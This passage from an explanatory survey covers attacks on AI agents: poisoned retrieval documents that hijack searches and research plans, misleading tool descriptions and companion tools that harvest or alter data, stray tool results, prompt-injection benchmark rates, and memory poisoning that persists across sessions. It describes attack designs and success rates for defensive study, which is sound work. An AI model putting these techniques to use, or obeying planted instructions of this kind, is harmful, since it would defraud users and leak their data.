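PoisonedRAG, one of the competing attacks, never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The order of the documents mattered as well as their content. When the researchers merged all the roles into one document, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 51% to 6% for QwQ-32B and from 39% to 12% for Qwen2.5. Without the final document, the attacker's answer never appeared, but Qwen2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA still fell from 68% to 24% because the agent was no longer working on the original question.

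In the main tests the attacker could watch the agent's reasoning and search queries, which some commercial services display. Without that view, KidnapRAG still succeeded in 23% to 38% of attempts on WebThinker. On HotpotQA, three defences left the attack with success rates between 4% and 66%, depending on the defence and the model.

In these tests, a successful attack made the agent give a harmful response unrelated to the question. This makes success easy to score, though a user would notice at once that something had gone wrong. The experiment is good evidence that planted documents can take over an agent's searches, but weaker evidence that they can make it give a believable false answer.

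### Steering a research plan

Deep research agents take this loop furthest. They break a broad question into subtasks, read up to hundreds of web pages and write a long report with citations. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-researcher, an open-source agent that runs an initial search before it lists its subtasks. They planted up to five documents per question. Each supported one step of a false story, such as the claim that mainstream fusion research has failed and a fringe method is taking over, and together they looked like independent sources reaching the same conclusion.

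A language model picked 30 claims from each report and checked which matched claims in the planted documents. The damage score is the share that matched, with claims about causes or how to view the topic weighted more heavily than plain facts. The score averaged 26.4% over 25 questions when the five planted documents had to compete with real web results.

Planted documents could raise the score by supplying more false evidence or by changing the plan. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then repeated the later searches with each list, making either one or five planted documents available.

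| Subtask list taken from | One planted document in later searches | Five planted documents in later searches |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Under the plan that planted text had barely influenced, four extra documents had no additional effect, because the agent rarely ran searches that would retrieve them. The more heavily influenced plan did damage even with a single document available. The bottom-right cell roughly repeats the main experiment, which scored 26.4%, so a gap of three points may be noise, but the gap between 14.1% and 22.8% is harder to dismiss.

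Pan and colleagues' remedy is to have software put the user's original question back into the prompt each time the agent plans more work. On ten questions, this cut the score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality of the reports. The remedy does not remove the planted documents, so an attacker who keeps them close to the original question can still get them into the evidence.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, only nine of which dealt with planning, and presented an attack that changes the criteria an agent uses to compare products. One planted page is an ordinary buying guide that agrees with mainstream opinion and never mentions the attacker's product, but adds an invented measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. Two other pages discuss the measure and report that the attacker's product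 scores far above its rivals.

They tested this in an offline collection of pages about 20 kinds of product, with made-up brands so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The agent ran three rounds of searches and then ranked five products. Without an attack it always chose the best one. The attacker wanted the third-best product to come first, and got that result in these shares of runs:

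| Three planted pages | 18 genuine pages per product type | 6 genuine pages per product type |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the product | 0% | 6% |
| Praise plus an instruction to the AI | 5% | 1% |
| The invented measure | 16% | 28% |

The agent read the pages of plain praise in every run and cited them in almost every report, but the genuine pages outweighed them. None of the genuine pages mentioned the invented measure, so none disputed it. The agent searched for the measure by name in 72% of runs with the larger collection and 88% with the smaller one, and at least 96% of reports mentioned it.

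The attack could also work without changing the agent's plan. With the smaller collection, the agent found the pages about the measure in the first round in 82% of runs, using ordinary queries. When limited to a single round of searching, two of the models still put the attacker's product first in 5 runs out of 80, compared with 10 out of 80 with three rounds. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that repeated planning strengthened the attack without being essential to it.

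Luo and colleagues also tried a defence based on Pan and colleagues' idea. Pan and colleagues put the original question back into the prompt, whereas this defence discarded follow-up queries whose vectors were too far from the question's. It didn't help. It reduced searches for the invented measure, but the attacker's product still came first in 20% of runs. This is evidence against filtering queries by similarity, but it doesn't show how well Pan and colleagues' method would have worked.

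### From one report to the next

Luo and colleagues describe three ways planted content spreads through research. In one, retrieved text feeds back into planning. In another, the agent accepts a false claim, which the report may then repeat in several places with a citation each time.

The WARP attack changed about 13 words on a page that agents already retrieved often, such as a forum thread. In simulated research runs, agents retrieved the altered page 57% to 76% of the time, and 38% to 51% of reports cited it. The agents left out some of what they found, but a planted claim that reached a report came with a reference. Checking the reference wouldn't expose the claim, because the page does contain it.

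More rounds of research can also make a false claim harder to recognise. Pan and colleagues compared shallower and deeper runs with three planted documents. The overall score stayed between 13% and 16%, but in deeper runs the contamination included less slanted framing and more claims stated as plain fact. A reader might be warier of a report that keeps stressing a country's "strategic vulnerability" than of a figure derived from the same source.

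Finally, the finished report can itself become a source. Suppose Dana saves her assistant's report on Harrow Paper in the shared folder. A month later, a colleague's assistant retrieves both the report and the planted page behind it, and the two agree. The assistant couldn't tell from the similarity scores that the report was based on the page. An agent that writes its conclusions to long-term memory could create a similar loop without publishing anything.

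Luo and colleagues argue for this last route but don't measure it. The nearest evidence is BRRA, an attack described by Tran and colleagues. The attacker plants biased documents, then deliberately keeps the loop going by repeatedly adding new ones based on the system's own biased answers. It is unknown how often ordinary publishing and saving would do the same.

### Would this work outside the laboratory?

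Success rates are probably much lower in practice. A reranker stopped most PoisonedRAG attempts, agents that search repeatedly resisted most of the older attacks, and pages of plain praise had little effect on Luo and colleagues' agents. Pan and colleagues call their web scores an upper bound because their simulation ignores domain authority, freshness and spam filtering. Choi and colleagues assume that the search index includes the attacker's pages. None of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' review poisoned a commercial deep research product and followed the attack through to the final report.

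The published rates therefore cover only the part of the attack after a planted page reaches the search results. A real attacker first needs a search engine to index the page and rank it for a query the attacker hasn't seen, and then needs the model to rely on it. If only one planted page in a hundred reached the results, an attack that works half the time after that point would succeed once in two hundred attempts.

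Attackers can improve those odds by designing for the reranker, as Nie and colleagues did, by editing a page that already ranks well, as in WARP, or by choosing subjects on which little genuine material exists. Luo and colleagues' attack worked better with six genuine pages than with eighteen. When Pan and colleagues gave the attacker control of the agent's own document store, where no web pages competed, two or three planted documents were enough for a high score. Some defences answer from each retrieved document separately and then combine the answers, but they rely on most of those documents being genuine, which wasn't true of Dana's top five.

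It is unclear whether more capable models would help much. Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable to KidnapRAG than the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B, but they come from different families, so size may not be the reason. In Luo and colleagues' smaller collection, the invented measure changed the top choice in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash, 30% with Kimi-K3 and 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The measure appeared in every DeepSeek report but rarely decided the ranking. All three models ran with thinking mode off, so the results may understate what they can do.

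Telling the agent to cross-check its sources also cut the attack's success, from 20% to 8.8% for Qwen and DeepSeek together. But when there was no attack, the same instruction lowered the share of runs that chose the best product from 100% to 86.2%. Most of the other runs ended with no recommendation.

The objection looks strong for popular questions on the open web, where a planted page has to outrank many good pages and then contradict them. It is much weaker for Dana's shared folder, because only one genuine document may contain her supplier's account number, and outsiders send files to the firm every day.

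## Misleading tools and tool results

Besides searching the shared folder, Dana's assistant may have tools for looking up suppliers, converting currencies and making payments. Each tool adds a description to the context before the model chooses the tool, and a result after it runs. Either can lead the assistant to take a wrong action, and a result can do so even when it is entirely true.

| What goes wrong | Example |
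|---|---|
| A description biases the choice of tool | A new currency converter advertises itself as the fastest and most reliable, so the model picks it over the one the firm normally uses |
| A result carries false data | The converter returns a rate that is 10% too high, and Dana overpays |
| A genuine result reaches the wrong task or arrives at the wrong time | An approval for last month's invoice turns up while the assistant is handling this month's |
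| A result carries instructions | The supplier lookup returns Harrow Paper's record with an extra line telling the assistant to forward Dana's inbox |

The model can also call the wrong tool without any misleading text, but that is its own error.

### Descriptions that get a tool chosen

A model chooses tools without seeing their code. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, write the choice as

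$$T_i=\mathrm{select}(S_i,D)$$

where $S_i$ is the context at step $i$ and $D$ is the set of tool descriptions. Whoever publishes a tool writes its entry in $D$, so the choice depends partly on advertising copy.

In one test, Li and colleagues gave an agent running Qwen2.5 both Google Search and a competing search tool whose description advertised quick answers. The agent chose the competing tool for all 30 queries. Such claims had less effect on Llama 3.1, partly because it tended to call whichever tool came first in the list.

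An attacker can present a malicious tool as an aid to one the agent already uses, rather than as a better alternative. For instance, a Yahoo tool for financial news needs a company's stock ticker, so the researchers added a tool described as converting company names into tickers. GPT-4o mini could already supply the tickers, but the agent still called the new tool. Tools described as checking input formats or handling error messages worked in much the same way.

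Reviewing tool descriptions in advance would catch some misleading ones, but a tool can load its description from a remote server when the agent starts, after any review has finished. Honest developers also write phrases such as "ALWAYS USE THIS" in their descriptions, so pushy wording is only weak evidence that a tool is meant to mislead.

Some malicious tool descriptions tell the agent to act only when a condition is met. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a fake translation tool whose description told the agent to call it whenever a certain garbled string appeared. For most models, the attack's success rate soon fell to almost zero as the string was placed later in a 20-round task, apparently because the model no longer connected the string with a description much earlier in the context. When the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reasoning, mentioning the corrupted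 text, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B went from never calling the tool to calling it roughly 90% of the time. They then designed strings that led models to produce such an opening unaided. A one-round test can therefore overstate how well a crude attack works in longer tasks, and an attack's failure in a long task doesn't show that the agent is safe from a better one.

### Reading and altering another tool's data

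Once an agent calls a malicious tool, the tool can obtain data meant for other tools, which Li and colleagues call harvesting. In LangChain and LlamaIndex, the two agent-building frameworks they studied, tools may not be able to read each other's results directly, but the model can read them all and fills in whatever inputs a tool requests. One test tool's stated purpose was to check whether a location matched the user's whereabouts, which made its request for the user's current address seem justified. If the address was in the context, the model supplied it, and the tool could send it to the attacker's server.

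They use "polluting" to mean altering data. A tool that runs before its target can change the input. For example, a helper for YouTube searches replaced a query about a political candidate with one about a scandal. A tool that runs afterwards can change the output. One posed as a financial data validator and raised the stock prices by 10%. In another run, an agent looking for Netflix's share price ended up with Nike's ticker. A tool that offered to "validate" Harrow Paper's account number could likewise give Dana an altered number, and nothing in its output would look like a command.

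Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to see how many real tools this could affect. For each target tool, Chord generated a malicious companion and gave both to a test agent. Chord made five attempts with the companion set to run before the target and five with it set to run after. The researchers tested 66 of the 281 tools in the two frameworks' public collections, leaving out those that needed paid accounts or elaborate set-up.

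| Attack succeeded at least once | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion inserted itself next to the target | 27 | 23 | 50 (75%) |
| Companion harvested data | 27 | 21 | 48 (72%) |
| Companion polluted data | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The percentages are shares of all 66 tools, rounded down. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if at least one attempt in either position worked, so 75% is not the chance that a given attack succeeds. Many attacks were still reliable. Among the tools where insertion worked, the median success rate was 100% for companions that ran first, and 60% (LangChain) or 80% (LlamaIndex) for those that ran second.

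Calling the 50 tools "vulnerable" is also slightly unfair, because they did what their makers intended. The weakness lies in letting a model pass data freely among tools from different publishers. The experiment assumes that a malicious tool is already installed. This is plausible because, as Li and colleagues point out, LangChain recommends importing tools in bundles and some repositories accept submissions without review. But they don't measure how often malicious tools get installed.

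Four existing defences made little difference on a sample of ten targets. Companions that ran first inserted themselves in 77.8% of attempts without a defence and in 60.5% to 76.9% with one. Companions that ran second did so in 73.3% of attempts without a defence and in 56.5% to 79.0% with one. With so few targets, some of that spread is probably noise. Most of these defences look for strange instructions in tool results or remove tools that seem irrelevant, but a well-made companion tool looks relevant and gives no strange instructions.

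Li and colleagues suspect that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they are better at inferring why a companion might be useful. When companions ran first, insertion succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. But Llama 4 Scout often made faulty tool calls, which also makes an agent harder to hijack through its tools. The trend may not hold for today's best models, since none of the three is close to them in capability.

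### Genuine results in the wrong context

Checking where a result came from would expose some of these changes. If the supplier lookup signed its results cryptographically, software could detect that a companion tool had swapped the account number. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that a signature would not reveal, because the result is real and unaltered. In the paper's example, an agent checks the status of order 1837 in one task. The result then reaches an unrelated task, where the agent is supposed to cancel order 2941 but cancels order 1837 instead.

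They define a binding function $\mathcal B(r,C)$, which equals 1 if result $r$ is valid for use in context $C$ and 0 if it isn't. The failure, which they call misbinding, is

$$\mathcal B(r_s,C_s)=1,\qquad \mathcal B(r_s,C_t)=0$$

where $r_s$ is the result, $C_s$ is the context that produced it and $C_t$ is the context that uses it. An authenticity check looks only at $r_s$ and its origin. These are the same on both sides, so the check must give the same answer for both, and one of those answers is wrong. To find out whether a result applies here, software also has to look at the current task.

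Misbinding can happen without an attacker. Agent software keeps tool results in queues, caches and saved checkpoints so that it can resume work after an interruption, and a bug in any of these can deliver a result to the wrong place. Zhi and colleagues cite a security flaw in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that could send correct responses to the wrong clients.

ReplayBench is a benchmark that deliberately gives agents in a sandbox genuine tool results from other tasks. Its main test ran eight models on three frameworks across seven kinds of work, including email, banking and file sharing, with ten trials of each combination. In each trial, the agent received one such result, and a separate program then checked whether it had left the sandbox in a wrong state, for example by sending the wrong attachment.

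| Model | Trials ending in a wrong state |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% |

The average was 64.9%, and 64 of the 168 combinations went wrong in every trial. The choice of framework made little difference, with averages ranging from 60.7% to 68.6% across the three. Zhi and colleagues also report 98.9% for the full benchmark of 19 kinds of work, but only for GPT-5.5 on LlamaIndex.

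These rates apply only when a tool result is misleading. The benchmark doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

In the main test, the stray result named the wrong order or file, which gave the model a clue that something was wrong. Zhi and colleagues removed this clue in three further tests on file sharing. The result concerned the right file, but the approval was out of date, the agent had already acted on it, or it arrived before an earlier step was complete. Across all models and frameworks, 64 of 72 combinations failed every time. Qwen3.8-Max, which had never shared the wrong file in the main test, failed every time in these tests. Claude Opus 5 did better than most, but with the outdated approval it failed every trial on at least one framework.

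Giving the model more information reduced its errors but did not eliminate them. When GPT-5.5 received a very old result, it went wrong in all ten trials if the result's age was hidden and in six of ten if the age was visible. A notice that the authorisation had been revoked cut the errors from ten in ten trials to two in ten, which is still too many for a payment system.

Resisting prompt injection turned out to be a different skill from handling a stray tool result. The researchers repeated some trials with the same stray result plus an explicit instruction to act on the wrong item. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed every trial with the unmodified result and none with the instruction added, presumably because the instruction looked suspicious and the genuine result didn't.

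Ordinary software checks did much better. Zhi and colleagues tested three of them with GPT-5.5 on email and file-sharing tasks. The first accepts a result only if it answers the exact call the current task made. The second gives each result a ticket that can authorise only one action. The third rejects an action if the item has changed since the result was produced. Each check eliminated the errors in these tests without blocking legitimate actions. A simpler check that compares only the item's identifier would have protected order 1837, but it would not have protected Dana if the assistant had acted twice on the same approval to pay Harrow Paper.

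### Instructions in tool results

Prompt injection through tool results has been measured for longer. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang et al., 2025) added attacks to the last tool response in 200 recorded tasks and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each one worked. Against GPT-4o, attempts to extract user data succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for attempts to dictate part of its output and 26.0% for attempts to replace its task. The data extraction attacks lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate only from 75.5% to 73.1%, so a user would have had little reason to notice them.

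Larger models weren't uniformly safer. Going from the 7-billion to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 cut data theft from 93.7% to 77.8% but raised dictated output from 28.3% to 37.0%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that dictated output resembles an ordinary user request, and larger models follow such requests more faithfully. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date.

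The best-known test of this kind is AgentDojo, which Patlan and colleagues adapted for their cryptocurrency benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates offices, banks, travel services and Slack workspaces whose contents the agent's tools can change. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. For example, the user might ask for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. AgentDojo places the attacker's text inside realistic content, such as the body of an email or a file (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

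When the agent finishes, AgentDojo uses fixed code, rather than a second language model, to check the simulated accounts for changes such as a transfer of money. AgentDojo can also give the attacker's task to the agent as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task even when asked openly, its failure to do it under attack is little evidence that it is secure.

The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, and its creators called their own attacks "relatively simple". Researchers still use it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. But a good score now means less. OpenAI reported in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests no longer revealed.

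### Current rates for frontier models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026, uses a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work across many models, and it replaced a test that Claude models had nearly saturated. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the main results, which are that an attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

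Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the tracker's figures for Google and Nvidia, also within 15 attacks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives one for Moonshot.

| Model | Developer | Source of the figure | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2.0% |
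| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Gray Swan | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Gray Swan | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Gray Swan | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Gray Swan | 94.3% |

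The two sets of figures may come from different attacks, so we can't tell from 2.0% and 2.3% whether Anthropic or Google is ahead. Anthropic also got its figures by testing its rivals on a benchmark it helped build. Gray Swan's tracker gives those figures some support, since it puts Anthropic's models close behind the two Gemini models. The attacks in Anthropic's test appear to be a prepared set. If so, the attacker gets 15 tries but can't rewrite an attack after seeing why it failed.

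According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 97.13% against attacks hidden in outside content and 99.99% against direct ones. If the score is the share of test cases in which the model resisted the attack, it failed in about 2.9% of the indirect cases. That figure can't be compared with the table without knowing how many attempts each case allowed and whether the attacker adapted.

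Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to figures VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards around the model reduced that to 57.1%.

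The ranking of the models can also change between evaluations. Sonnet 5 had the worst result of the three in the table above, but it had the best in another evaluation in the Opus 5 card, run with safeguards off and extended thinking on. Anthropic reports attack success rates in that evaluation of 0.93% for Sonnet 5, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the most encouraging figure, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence), and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

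### What a low rate means over many attacks

Suppose an attack on Dana's assistant works 1% of the time. This is a realistic figure: PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for an Anthropic test in which the attacker adapted and combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk. If each exposure succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in $n$ exposures is

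$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defence stops 99% of attacks ($p=0.01$) and the assistant reads $n=100$ attacks, the probability that at least one gets through is $P=1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. Most of Dana's emails are harmless and don't count towards $n$, but an attacker can send a hundred hostile ones at almost no cost.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks at one, ten and 100 attempts. To test this assumption, the table compares these rates and those above with what the formula predicts from the first-attempt rate.

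| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, and the gap is largest after many attempts. A likely reason is that some tasks are more vulnerable than others. If each attack has a 10% chance of success on 10% of tasks and the other 90% are immune, the average success rate on a first attempt is 1%. After 100 attacks on each task, attacks have succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable tasks, so the overall rate is about 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts.

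Other kinds of dependence favour the attacker. An attacker who can see how the agent responded may improve the next attempt, raising $p$ as the attacks continue. If we know only that each of 100 exposures has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success could be anything from 1% to 100%. It is 1% if all the attacks succeed or fail together, and 100% if exactly one of the 100 succeeds every time. The exposures may also differ within a single session, as they did when Zhou and colleagues moved their garbled string from one round to another.

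Dependence between failures also affects how the damage is spread. Suppose a thousand firms use the same model, and a fraudster sends them all the same email. If the attack succeeds 1% of the time and failures are independent, about ten firms would lose money. If the firms' assistants are set up alike, the email is more likely to work on nearly all of them or nearly none. The average rate looks the same whether failures are independent or shared, until somebody sends an email that works.

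## How one poisoned input persists across sessions

An agent that saves hostile text to its long-term memory, as ElizaOS did, can act on it long after the attacker has gone. This is memory poisoning, and it needs a chain of events: the agent reads the text, writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Once the agent has read the text, the chance that a given later task goes wrong is

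$$P=w\cdot r\cdot a$$

where $w$ is the chance that the agent writes the hostile content to memory, $r$ is the chance that it later retrieves what it wrote, and $a$ is the chance that it acts on what it retrieved. Published studies report different parts of this product, so a figure above 90% for one link can go with a low risk overall.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues sort memory writes into four channels by what triggers the write and what decides its content. They assume an outside attacker who can't see the memory or type as the user and can only put text where the agent will read it.

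The simplest channel is an explicit instruction, where Dana tells the assistant to remember something and it saves what she said. Because no boundary separates instructions from data, an instruction in a supplier's document to remember that Dana skips second approvals may work as if she had typed it.

Many agents also have a line in the system prompt telling them to save whatever seems relevant or important. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, used wording of this kind. An attacker then doesn't need to tell the agent to save anything, because the instruction is vague enough that a plausible false statement about how the firm pays its suppliers fits it as well as a true one does.

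Compaction is the third channel, because some agents save the summary of a full or finished session to long-term memory. Unless the model is told to filter by source, it tends to keep whatever comes up often, so a document that makes the same false claim in three different wordings is more likely to get it into the summary. The attacker can also influence when compaction happens, since a long document helps fill the context and trigger compaction while the hostile text is still there.

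The last channel is the set of skills an agent saves from its own experience. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, can save a skill after it completes an unfamiliar job or recovers from an error. If an attacker has slipped an extra step into that job, the skill will include it. HERMES also revises its skills as it uses them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound, including one that sends a copy of every invoice to a stranger. Dash and colleagues expect later revisions to build on such a step until other steps depend on it, but they infer this from the design and didn't follow a skill through many revisions.

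None of the four channels normally includes a check between the decision to save something and the save itself.

### Why HERMES was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 test cases and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts. In each test, the agent did a task that involved hostile text. A second model then checked the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Finally, the agent received a related question in a new session, and the second model judged whether the response followed the planted entry.

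In this table, "followed" is the share of successfully written entries that affected the later session, and "both" is the product of the two figures before it.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | Followed | Both | HERMES: written | Followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
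| Claim repeated so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Hostile step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

For the command that waits for a "yes", the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.76\times0.9276\approx0.71$ on HERMES and $0.6789\times0.1379\approx0.09$ on OpenClaw. The two agents saved the command about equally often, so nearly all of the gap comes from what happened afterwards. HERMES puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads a memory only if the model calls a search tool.

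With false facts, much of the difference between HERMES and OpenClaw arises when the agents save information to memory. OpenClaw saved only one false fact in twelve. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, and it starts condensing its memory at 2,200 characters, less than a page of text.

These explanations are plausible, but the agents differ in many ways and MPBench didn't isolate the effect of any one difference. A cleaner test would give OpenClaw's search tool to HERMES and change nothing else. The benchmark also used only one model. In the email, Slack and web cases, it placed the hostile text next to the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas in real use the text would come back from a tool call. The label may have made the agents more careful than usual, but the set-up also guaranteed that they received the text.

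### Following one insertion through many tasks

MPBench stops after one later session, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a single insertion for much longer. The researchers combined office, travel, banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo into 155 trajectories of up to 60 tasks. Each task is a separate session, and only the memory and the simulated accounts carry over. They add the attacker's text to a single tool result, normally in the first session, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. In the banking trajectories, for instance, the attacker wants a $10 transfer to a particular account.

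The benchmark compares five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model and tasks from one area at a time, the results were:

| Memory system | Hostile text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 45.70% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 38.71% |
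| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 16.67% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 14.52% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 24.73% |

A-MEM, which saves each session as a note and links it to related notes, retrieved hostile text in 89.84% of later tasks. The agent acted on that text in 23.39% of those tasks, or about one in five later tasks overall.

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so retrieval explains more of the difference between them than storage does. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return only short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored record contained the hostile text word for word, but the search results did not. In Memora, by contrast, a harmless fact may carry a link to the session it came from, and following that link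 brings the hostile text into the context.

The last two columns show how the damage is spread. With Letta, the text affected 15.30% of later tasks and 16.67% of runs, so when it affected a run, it seems to have influenced most of the later tasks in that run. This is probably because Letta always loads a block of core memory. A-MEM's damage was spread over far more runs. In longer trajectories that mixed the four areas, the share of tasks affected under Letta stayed near 15% even more than 30 sessions after the insertion, while it declined under the other four systems.

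Both benchmarks report a "retrieval success rate" (RSR), but they define it differently. MPBench's RSR is the share of successfully written entries that influenced later behaviour, while MemoryDojo's is the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved hostile text, whether or not it acted on it. HERMES's 92.8% is therefore not comparable with A-MEM's 89.8%. The agent with A-MEM did what the attacker wanted in only 21% of tasks.

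### Persistence and propagation

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways hostile text can resurface: persistence, where the agent retrieves an entry from the original write, and propagation, where it retrieves a later entry that also carries the hostile content. For example, Dana's assistant might retrieve a false rule about copying invoices to an outside address, follow it, and save a record of the job, creating a new memory that contains the rule. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of what each session saves, so hostile content can spread only if the agent repeats it in its actions or writing, or if the memory system incorporates it into other entries. An agent that saved its whole context might spread it faster.

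When A-MEM retrieved hostile text, the text came only from the original entry in 60.3% of cases, only from later entries in 8.0%, and from both in 31.7%. Deleting the original entry just before the search would therefore still have left hostile text in the results in about 40% of these cases.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, adapt the attack text to each memory system over several rounds, using feedback from a separate set of practice tasks. With the adapted text, the share of later tasks affected rose from 21.0% to 44.0% for A-MEM and from 15.3% to 46.3% for Letta. Later entries also appeared in more of the retrievals under all five systems. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries could make a false rule look like established practice. The results are consistent with this, but a more persuasive text would also produce more copies because the agent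 obeys it more often.

An attack's immediate effect was a poor guide to its later effect. With Mem0, the adapted text succeeded 9.7% of the time in the session where the agent first read it, compared with 21.0% for the original text. But it affected 21.0% of later tasks, compared with 7.9% for the original. Testing only the first session would therefore have made the adapted text look less dangerous than the original.

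### When memory is already full of other things

These trajectories begin with an empty memory, which makes the attack look more effective than it otherwise would. MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, drew the same criticism. According to *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), a MINJA attacker only sends the agent queries. Earlier work such as AgentPoison assumed that the attacker could edit the memory directly. The wording of MINJA's queries steers how the agent works through them, and the agent's software then saves that work as experience to reuse. This would do the most damage where an agent pools the experience of several users, because the attacker's queries can then shape the answers other users get.

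*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) calls MINJA's success rates alarmingly high but questions whether the test conditions resemble a working system. It studies an agent that writes database queries to retrieve patient records for clinicians. In a hospital, such an agent would accumulate many legitimate queries from different kinds of user, and the number of past cases it retrieved would vary with their relevance. A planted case that is easily retrieved from a handful of records might therefore never be retrieved once there are thousands.

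MemoryDojo measures this for a different kind of attack. The agent's memory takes in about 50 harmless conversations before the hostile text arrives. The fair baseline is the same mixed tasks run from an empty memory, not the single-area results above.

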